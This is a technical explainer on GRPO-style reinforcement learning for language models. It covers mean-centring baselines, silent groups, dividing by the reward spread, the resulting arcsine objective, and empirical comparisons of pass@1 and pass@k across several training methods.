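Each pair moves the policy towards the better answer and away from the worse one in proportion to the difference in reward, so a pair with equal rewards has no effect. Statisticians call an average over all such pairs a U-statistic. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this form to compare GRPO-type training with a hypothetical algorithm whose baseline is the policy's exact expected reward on each prompt. The two are asymptotically equivalent in performance, even though GRPO has to estimate its baseline.

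### Difficulty as shared luck

An answer's reward depends partly on the prompt's difficulty, which is the same for every answer in the group. If a prompt becomes harder and every reward drops by the same amount, the group mean drops by that amount too, so the advantages stay the same.

The earlier example of easy and hard problems, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, shows how much noise this removes. The average squared advantage is a rough measure of the noise. On a prompt of either kind, it equals the variance of the reward, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, plus the average squared error of the baseline as an estimate of the expected reward.

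| Baseline | Easy prompt (p = 0.9) | Hard prompt (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Running average over both kinds of prompt (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean of seven other answers | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Exact expected reward | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Subtracting the average reward of seven other answers removes nearly all the noise that a baseline can remove. On the hard prompt, the running average of 0.5 is worse than no baseline, because it is further from the true value of 0.1 than zero is. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* calls the expected reward the baseline with the least variance. This holds only if the gradients of well-rewarded and poorly rewarded answers are about equally long. In general, the best baseline gives more weight to the rewards of answers with longer gradients.

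The other answers' average partly reflects individual luck, so it is best to subtract only a fraction of it, as with a colleague's output in a pay scheme. With half easy and half hard prompts, the shared variance is 0.16 and the individual variance is 0.09, so the best fraction is 0.64 with one other answer and 0.93 with seven. With seven, the best baseline would move their average slightly towards the overall average of 0.5, but this lowers the noise variance only from 0.103 to 0.102, so subtracting the full average works almost as well.

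Holmström's employer and policy training subtract the average for different reasons. The employer filters out shared luck to protect risk-averse workers from swings in their pay. A policy has no income to insure, but subtracting a baseline gives a less noisy estimate of the same expected update, so training needs fewer samples or can take larger steps. Unlike a pay scheme, the baseline is not part of the objective, which remains the expected reward.

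### Silent groups

A silent group is one whose rewards are all equal, so that it contributes nothing to the update. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, all G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a silent group is therefore

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group are wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Subtracting the group average then leaves every reward at zero, so the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Eight right answers would have the same effect, but the chance of that is negligible.

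| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no training signal. When they drew groups of eight from the recorded answers, the share was within two percentage points of this figure.

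Groups whose answers all receive the same reward waste computation, and this waste is greatest when groups are small. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that, with four answers per prompt, mean-centring raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 2.9 percentage points. A fixed rule that gives +1 to every right answer and −1 to every wrong one reached 73.8%, 45.4 points higher than mean-centring. With eight answers per prompt, mean-centring recovered much of the loss, but the fixed rule kept a large advantage.

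The fixed rule is equivalent to subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 and doubling the result. By the proof above, its average update on each prompt points the same way as the mean-centred one but is about 2.7 times as long (2/0.75). Its lead may therefore come partly from larger steps and partly from the all-wrong groups, which under a constant baseline push the policy away from the answers it just gave. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead adds a common non-zero advantage to silent groups when augmentation is triggered. This biases the update, but the paper proves a bound on the bias and shows that training still converges approximately.

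DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) uses dynamic sampling, which Bay and Yearick describe as sampling more groups than the batch needs and discarding the silent ones, so that every group in the final batch contributes to the update. If 44% of groups are silent, the program must generate about 1.8 times as many groups as the batch holds.

### The claim that the group average is biased

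Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that mean-centring treats hard and easy prompts unfairly. They compare the advantage computed from the group mean with a true advantage, which subtracts the policy's actual success rate p. Their main theorem looks only at mixed groups, which contain at least one right and one wrong answer. In such groups, the average value of the group mean is

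$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

In mixed groups, the expected baseline is above p if p is below one half, and below p if p is above one half. With eight answers and p = 0.1, it is 0.176, which is 0.076 too high, so the advantages are too low by the same amount on average. If p is below 1/G, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, because a group with at least one right answer has a mean of at least 1/G. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much.

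The formula is correct, but the restriction to mixed groups is disputed. Yang and colleagues justify it by pointing out that silent groups produce no update. Leaving those groups out does not affect training, but it changes the average. A hard prompt produces a mixed group only when the policy succeeds more often than usual, so the mean reward in these groups must exceed p. Over all groups, the average of the group mean is exactly p. In the revised version, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the average error over all groups is zero, and they describe the finding more narrowly as a conditional bias within mixed groups.

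Training depends on the average update, and this can be worked out exactly for right-or-wrong rewards. Let v₊ be the average gradient of log π over the policy's right answers and v₋ the average over its wrong ones. Suk and Duan show that the true gradient of the success rate is p(1 − p)(v₊ − v₋). A group with k right answers has an average mean-centred update of

$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(v_+ - v_-)$$

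The average update for a given k has the same direction for every k, and only its length varies. The average of k(G − k) over all groups is G(G − 1)p(1 − p), so the average update over all groups is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, as the comparison with RLOO predicts. Silent groups add nothing to this average, so restricting it to mixed groups divides it by the probability of a mixed group, which increases its length but doesn't change its direction.

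The policy with two possible answers and p = 0.1 confirms this for G = 2. In a mixed group, the mean is 0.5, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.5 instead of the true 0.9, and the wrong one has −0.5 instead of −0.1. The update is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.25.

| Group | Probability | Update with the group mean | Update with the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.81 | 0 | 0.01 |
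| One right, one wrong | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Both right | 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Average over all groups | | 0.045 | 0.09 |

The average update of 0.045 is half the true gradient of 0.09, which matches the factor (2 − 1)/2. The average update is also half the true gradient for every other prompt, so hard prompts are not weakened relative to easy ones. Within mixed groups alone, the average update is 0.25, nearly three times the true gradient, even though the right answer's advantage is too small.

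Yang and colleagues also looked for the bias in data. They chose 50 problems that a model had solved once in eight attempts from each of two mathematics datasets, and sampled 128 answers to each problem. If the group mean of 1/8 overestimated the model's success rate on a problem, fewer than 16 of the 128 answers should be right. This was true of 24 problems in one dataset and 15 in the other, less than half of each. These counts do not contradict the theorem, which concerns different groups sampled for the same prompt. They show that a single success in eight often comes from an unlucky draw on an easier prompt.

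The paper seems to have drawn no published reply. When Venkatraman and colleagues call the group mean biased, they are referring only to the factor (G − 1)/G.

#### Refilling the batch

Dynamic sampling discards every group whose outputs all received the same reward before the update, so only mixed groups contribute to it. Whether this changes the relative weights of the prompts depends on how the program replaces the discarded groups.

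Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 50%, half have one of 5%, and each group has eight answers. The program keeps 99% of the groups from the easier prompts and 34% of those from the harder ones. If it refills the batch with newly drawn prompts, only about a quarter of the final batch comes from the harder prompts. But the average update from their kept groups is longer than the average over all their groups by a factor of 1/0.34, or about three, which exactly offsets their lower keep rate. Refilling therefore divides every prompt's expected update by the same overall keep rate, 66% here, which acts like a step size 1.5 times as large. This effective step size changes as the policy improves and the keep rate changes.

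If the program instead retries the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, each kind of prompt fills half the batch, but the harder prompts still produce larger updates. Relative to the easier prompts, they then count about three times as much as they would without filtering. Very easy prompts also gain weight, because their groups often produce no update either.

#### The proposed correction

Yang and colleagues call their correction History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting, or HA-DW. It keeps a running estimate C of the policy's accuracy over recent batches and treats a prompt as hard if its group mean is below C and as easy if it is above. It then multiplies each advantage by

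$$\lambda\, e^{\pm|\bar r - C|}$$

where λ is a constant. The sign is positive for right answers to hard prompts and wrong answers to easy ones, and negative for the rest.

Suppose that C is 0.5, λ is 1 and two of eight answers are right. The right answers' advantages grow by 28%, and the wrong answers' shrink by 22%. If six of the eight are right, these changes are swapped. If the prompts' true success rates are 25% and 75%, respectively, the average update from each group grows by about 16% and keeps its direction. At this setting, HA-DW therefore moves weight from prompts of medium difficulty to both hard and easy ones, although its stated aim is to learn more from hard prompts and less from easy ones.

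In their experiments, HA-DW raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points for all nine combinations of three models and three group-relative methods (GRPO, DAPO and GSPO). The models had three to eight billion parameters and were trained on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight answers per prompt. Over five repeated runs of GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.2 points across the benchmarks, too consistent to be chance. The gains were concentrated on hard problems, where accuracy on one benchmark rose by 3.4 points.

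Several results suggest that removing the conditional bias is not the main reason for these gains. The listed settings have filtering switched off in every run, including those with DAPO, so silent groups stayed in the batch and the updates averaged over all groups. The GRPO runs also divided by the standard deviation, so HA-DW was adjusting prompt weights that the division had already changed.

Larger groups are a more direct test because they shrink the bias without reweighting. Increasing the group from eight answers to 16 cuts the bias by about 70% for a prompt with p = 0.1. Yet with this change, plain GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model improved only from 46.5% to 47.0%, while HA-DW reached 48.7% with eight answers.

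The constant λ also accounts for much of the improvement. HA-DW reached 47.4% with λ = 1, and raising λ to 1.3 produced the rest of the 2.2-point gain. Because λ multiplies every advantage equally, regardless of difficulty, more than half of the gain may come from a better overall scale. Yang and colleagues varied λ only with the reweighting in place. Training plain GRPO with all its advantages multiplied by 1.3 would separate the two effects.

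## Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards

Mean-centring gives every prompt the same fraction of its true gradient. GRPO's second step, spread scaling, then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group with four right answers in eight has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its advantages double. A group with one right answer in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, so its advantages triple. Spread scaling therefore gives some prompts more weight relative to others, without changing the direction of any prompt's expected update.

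### The update from one group

Suppose that k of the G answers are right, with at least one right and one wrong. The share of right answers is μ = k/G, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ and each wrong one has −μ/σ. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is also known as its score vector. Write s̄₊ for the mean score vector of the right answers in the group and s̄₋ for that of the wrong ones. The update is then

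$$g = \mu\cdot\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar s_+ \;-\; (1-\mu)\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar s_- \;=\; \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) \;=\; \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

The last step holds because μ(1 − μ) equals σ². Bay and Yearick call this result the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division, the same calculation gives σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋), so dividing by σ changes the factor from σ² to σ.

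| Right answers out of eight | Factor with mean-centring alone (σ²) | Factor with GRPO (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Evenly split groups have the largest factor under both rules. Their factor is 2.3 times that of a group with a single right answer under mean-centring alone, and 1.5 times under GRPO.

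Bay and Yearick present the exact formula for a finite group as their main result. However, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already given it in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and credited it to earlier work. They also stated that it applies when there is no KL penalty and the training program takes one step per batch, so clipping has no effect.

Bay and Yearick also describe σ as the size of the update. This is literally true only in a model with one parameter per prompt, where the difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ is always 1. In a language model, this difference is a vector whose length varies from prompt to prompt. Suk and Duan call the average of this difference the Gradient Gap, and in their theory its length helps determine how large a step is safe.

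### The objective that GRPO maximises

As the group grows, μ approaches the policy's success rate p, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ approach the averages v₊ and v₋ over all the policy's right and wrong answers. The true gradient of the success rate is p(1 − p)(v₊ − v₋), so

$$g \;\to\; \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(v_+ - v_-) \;=\; \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;=\; \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

The final equality follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). With large groups, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, whereas mean-centring alone maximises the average of p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived this in October 2025, and Davis and Recht also derived it in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025).

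Statisticians have long used the same transformation on observed proportions. The share of successes in G trials has variance p(1 − p)/G, which depends on p. After the transformation, the variance is about 1/G for any p not too close to 0 or 1.

The function 2 arcsin √p rises steadily from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1, so for a single prompt, both objectives are highest when the policy always answers correctly. Davis and Recht point out that if a model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, the choice of objective doesn't change the optimum, though it may affect how training reaches it. For groups of any size, a prompt's average update is v₊ − v₋ multiplied by the average σ, so dividing by the spread changes the update's length but not its direction.

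This argument holds only when rewards take two values and the correct answer stays fixed. When the outcome is random, as in forecasting, dividing by the spread can push the policy towards overconfidence. It can also change the final policy when rewards depend on the rest of the group. Gao and colleagues found that, for one reward that encourages diverse answers, dividing by the spread moved the probability at which training settles by up to 0.19.

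#### How much each prompt counts

The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) measures how much the objective gains from a small rise in a prompt's success rate p. It is 2.0 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. Raising a success rate from 5% to 6% adds about 0.044 to the objective, compared with 0.020 for a rise from 50% to 51%.

These weights multiply the gradient of p, which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. If two prompts have equally long Gradient Gaps, GRPO's update is still shorter for the prompt with a 5% success rate than for the one with 50%, in a ratio of 0.22 to 0.50. With mean-centring alone, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.25.

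Weights are more even across prompts when groups are smaller, because prompts with extreme success rates often produce silent groups. Bay and Yearick write the average of σ as a sum over the possible values of k. Dividing this average by p(1 − p) gives the weight for any group size, shown here relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate.

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 64 | Large-group limit |
|---|---|---|---|
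| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% or 90% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% or 95% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 1.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

When groups have two or three answers, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so the division multiplies all advantages by the same constant and doesn't favour any prompt. For groups of G answers, the weight cannot exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 for eight answers, although the large-group formula has no upper limit. Software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that the objective becomes more like plain accuracy as this constant grows.

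Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for the average update to reach 95% of its large-group length. A prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 answers, and one with a 5% success rate needs 69. They conclude that a uniform group size gives hard prompts too few samples. This is a problem for anyone who wants the arcsine objective. Without dividing by the spread, the group size does not affect the weights between prompts.

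### The difficulty bias

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised the uneven weights as a "question-level difficulty bias". Rewards for questions that are too easy or too hard have a low standard deviation, so dividing by it gives those questions more weight. The paper notes that reinforcement learning programs commonly normalise advantages, but usually over a whole batch, so that every question has the same divisor. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), keeps the group mean but drops both the division by the standard deviation and a separate division by the length of each answer.

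The weights matter when raising the success rate on one prompt lowers it on another, which can happen because all prompts share the model's parameters. Suppose an update would raise one success rate from 5% to 7% and lower another from 50% to 47%. Average accuracy would fall by half a percentage point, but the arcsine objective would improve, because the first change adds 0.085 and the second subtracts 0.060. By symmetry, a rise from 93% to 95% would also outweigh the loss.

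#### Big-Math and a simulated run

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the bias on Big-Math from the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, over 64 attempts per problem. The model failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and solved 7.2% on every attempt. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total update under mean-centring and 24.7% under GRPO. The share of the update from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

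Few training programs use groups large enough for this limit to apply. With eight answers per prompt, 44% of groups are silent, and most of these come from the extreme problems. In a simulation with groups of this size, the extreme problems' share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

The simulation had 6,000 prompts and no language model. Each prompt had one parameter, the log-odds of a right answer, with a starting value based on the Big-Math success rates. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 99% with GRPO and 88% with mean-centring alone. DAPO was the fastest, but its dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many samples.

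These results confirm the formulas but are weak evidence about the difficulty bias in a real model. Each simulated prompt has its own parameter, so no prompt can improve at another's expense, and the weights affect only how fast each one improves. GRPO's updates are also at least twice as large as mean-centred ones at the same learning rate, because σ is never more than 0.5. Some of its lead on hard prompts could therefore come from larger steps. Bay and Yearick say the natural next test is a full language-model run, and leave open whether extra weight on the hardest prompts improves performance on problems outside the training range.

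### Reasons to keep or drop the division

One reason to keep the division is that it controls the size of the updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that policy-gradient training is sensitive to the scale of the advantages, because very large ones make the update too aggressive and tiny ones make it vanish. After spread scaling, the average squared advantage is 1 in every mixed group, whatever units the rewards are in. This helps most when a reward model gives scores with a much wider range for some prompts than for others. Right-or-wrong rewards vary less in scale even without the division. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that a mixed group of up to 16 answers has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so the divisors of any two such groups differ by a factor of about two at most.

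The same bound weakens one objection to the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. In a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage is at most 2.6, which occurs when only one answer is right. But the maximum rises to 7.9 in a group of 64, and the standard deviation of finely graded rewards can be arbitrarily small.

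Another reason to keep the division is that it gives extra weight to hard prompts, which mean-centring alone may improve very slowly. But it gives the same extra weight to prompts that the policy already solves 95% of the time, where there is little left to gain. Other rules favour only the hard prompts. Davis and Recht show that training on the right answers alone, with each group's right answers sharing a fixed total weight, comes close to maximising the average of log p. This gives a weight of 20 at p = 0.05 and about 1 at p = 0.95. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse a rule that multiplies GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong answers in the group. With large groups, the weight is then 4.4 at p = 0.05, 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.2 at p = 0.95. They consider this effectively equivalent to sampling harder problems more often, a method used to train Kimi 1.5.

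Suk and Duan's theory suggests that the extra weight on easy prompts could do harm. In their analysis, the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to 1 − p as the success rate p approaches one, but GRPO's step shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − p). At p = 0.99, GRPO's factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.10, ten times as large as 1 − p, while mean-centring alone gives a factor of 0.0099. They offer this overshooting as a hypothesis for why training sometimes stalls below 100% accuracy. Their calculation uses the large-group limit. With eight answers per group, GRPO's average factor at p = 0.99 is only 0.026, because in 92% of groups all eight answers are correct and provide no learning signal.

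The main reason to drop the division is that training then maximises average accuracy, which is what people usually measure afterwards. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation of the success rate to the success rate itself. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which give similar results with enough data, and they expect the best choice to vary by task.

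#### Scaling by the whole batch

A compromise is to subtract each group's own mean and then divide all the advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. This puts the advantages on a standard scale without giving any prompt extra weight, because every prompt in the batch has the same divisor. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 50% and half have 5%. With large groups, dividing by each group's standard deviation multiplies the advantages by 2.0 for the 50% prompts and 4.6 for the 5% prompts, while dividing by the batch standard deviation multiplies both by 2.6.

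*REINFORCE++* (2025) uses batch scaling. In one example, it takes four answers to each of 256 prompts and computes the statistics over all 1,024 answers, which is a large enough sample to make the divisor stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that many programs compute the divisor separately for each small minibatch (the part of a batch used for one update), which can make it noisy.

### Accuracy with and without the division

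The Dr. GRPO experiment in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed the division by the spread and the division by length together, so it doesn't show whether dividing by the spread affects accuracy on its own. The paper trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and reported similar accuracy with fewer tokens, especially in wrong answers. Removing the length division could explain the drop in tokens. Even so, *GEPO* (2025) cites the paper among earlier work that it says "extensively validated" removing the division by the spread. *GEPO*'s own test found slightly better performance without normalisation.

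Two larger projects compared the options and found little difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found similar performance whether it divided by the group's spread, divided by the batch's spread or didn't scale at all. It adopted batch scaling as theoretically sound and marginally better. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, found no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of answer length. It chose to scale by the minibatch, citing the difficulty bias.

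*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. One run of standard GRPO reached 52.6%, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The two Dr. GRPO runs differ by 1.5 points, almost as much as the 1.8 points between the better one and GRPO, so the experiment is too small to rank the methods.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* also tested both versions on simulated control tasks, in which a policy moves a pendulum or a simple robot. Their scores differed by at most 0.003 except in one variant of the pendulum task, where spread scaling did worse. Rewards in that task can take more than two values, and some starting positions led to almost the same total reward whatever the policy did. Dividing by the standard deviation gave these positions as much weight as those where the policy had the most to learn.

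The division seems to matter more when a policy has several rewards or acts in many steps. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it. The format was correct in 76% of answers with the division and 0% without it, compared with 5% before training. One possible reason is that when all the answers in a group earn the same reward for correctness, their rewards differ only because of format, and dividing by the small standard deviation enlarges that difference.

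*GAGPO* (2026) trained a policy to do household tasks in a text-based simulation and to shop on a simulated website, with a separate advantage for each step. Removing normalisation hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method, and replacing group scaling with batch scaling also hurt performance. This is the clearest evidence for scaling by the group, but the advantages in these tasks are more complicated than those computed from a single right-or-wrong reward per answer.

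Comparisons at a fixed learning rate also mix the effect of step size with the effect of the weights between prompts. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of up to 16, dropping the division makes every advantage two to four times smaller, so a method may do worse without it simply because its steps are too short. Batch scaling largely avoids this problem, so the close results in *Magistral* and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* are better evidence that the weights matter little for accuracy on such tasks.

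Current methods scale rewards differently. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that also covers later work, lists dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the batch's spread after subtracting the group mean, and not scaling at all. DAPO keeps GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. The survey also lists methods for several rewards that standardise each reward, add the results, and standardise the total.

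## Accuracy, range of solutions and length of answers

Group-relative training makes language models much more accurate, whether or not the method divides by the spread. In 2024, GRPO raised DeepSeekMath's accuracy by about five percentage points on both GSM8K (from 82.9%) and MATH (from 46.8%). In 2025, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a far larger pre-trained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The accuracy of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from about 16% to over 70% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard problems with whole-number answers. These figures are pass@1, the accuracy of single answers.

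Part of such a gain can come from correcting a poor starting point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular model for these experiments, on five mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 26.5% with the usual prompt template, 38.2% with no template and 51.4% after training with Dr. GRPO. Training added 25 points to the score with the template, but only 13 to the score without it. Llama-3.2-3B, which is weaker at mathematics, rose only from 3.3% to 6.8% with training. When it was first given extra pre-training on mathematical text, it rose from 6.0% to 14.8%.

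*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains only on the model's own correct answers. GRPO raised the accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning did not improve the accuracy of the model's most probable answer, even in the best of nine configurations. However, GRPO draws new answers after every update, while a single round of fine-tuning uses only answers from the original model, so the comparison does not isolate the value of learning from wrong answers.

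### GRPO, RLOO and PPO on the same model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the same software to run six methods on one pre-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each run used 2,000 competition problems, eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. They tested the results on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and on 821 new problems from the same collection as the 2,000. Besides pass@1, the table gives pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right. All figures are percentages.

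| Method | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |

All six methods more than doubled pass@1 on the new problems. GRPO's score is three points below RLOO's, but it comes from step 150, and GRPO reached 28.3% by step 450. A gap of this size may only reflect how fast each method learns. ReMax did worst. Its baseline is the reward of the policy's most probable answer, and Yue and colleagues suspect that a baseline of either 0 or 1 makes the updates too noisy.

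Comparisons with PPO vary more, probably because PPO depends on how well its critic learns. In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each method. On GSM8K, PPO averaged 80.5% and GRPO 80.8%. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, PPO averaged 55.3% and GRPO 67.1%, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. But in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), the same base model scored almost the same after 250 steps of training on Countdown with PPO (0.567) and GRPO (0.575), where accuracy makes up 90% of the score. In *TPPO* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 11.6% to 16.3% with PPO and to 19.0% with GRPO. With a change to its critic, PPO reached 19.9%.

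RLOO and GRPO perform about equally well. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a model to locate items on a computer screen, starting both methods from the same checkpoint. RLOO averaged 65.7% and GRPO averaged 65.3%. Group size seems to matter more. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found higher accuracy with eight answers per prompt than with two, for both GRPO and DAPO.

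### One attempt and many attempts

A model can become more accurate on average and still solve fewer problems when given several attempts at each. Suppose it solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 50% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 10% to 25%. With eight attempts at each problem, the share it solves on average falls from 57% to just under 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50% because the model never solves the second problem.

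To look for this effect, Yue and colleagues measured pass@k for k up to 1,024. They sampled n answers to each problem, counted the c right ones and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain at least one right answer. If two of eight answers are right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. The models included Llama-3.1-8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5, before and after other teams had trained them with GRPO. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images.

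The trained models did better at k = 1, but the untrained ones overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at k = 128. The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, and the untrained one solved the same 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model could solve all but one of them. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ways of reasoning.

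Lucky guesses are a serious problem for such a test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six, excluding one ambiguous case. Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck, and the curves crossed there too.

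Their record of one GRPO run shows when the loss occurs.

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 rises by 15 points and pass@256 falls by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rises by three points and pass@256 falls by more than four. After 150 steps, PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ had not lost any pass@256 on these problems, and every method was above the untrained model on MATH500. The claim that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is therefore much better supported for long training than for short training.

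#### The replies

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 can hide real learning, because continued training on problems the model already solves lowers the figure regardless of what else the model learns. It found that some problems the starting model could not solve became solvable during training. Chance alone can produce this result, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all of 256 attempts 60% of the time and may then solve it in the next 256 without any training. A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing pass@256 over whole benchmarks. Pass@256 rose above its starting level when the model was updated only on problems with no success in eight attempts, while training on problems with higher success rates could cause progressively larger declines.

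Plain GRPO does not always narrow the range of solutions. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), it raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 6.4% to 9.2% and left pass@256 unchanged at 46.7%. On AIME 2024, pass@256 rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30, but on another test set it fell from 100% to 90.6%. A modified version, GRPO-N, reached a pass@256 of 66.7% on AIME 2025. Other changes to the training have similar effects. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025), a variant called RAPO scored 80.0% at pass@1024 on AIME 2025, against 65.7% for GRPO, though guessing could account for much of either score. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports solutions to problems that the starting model missed in 256 attempts, while ordinary training raised pass@256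 little and sometimes lowered it.

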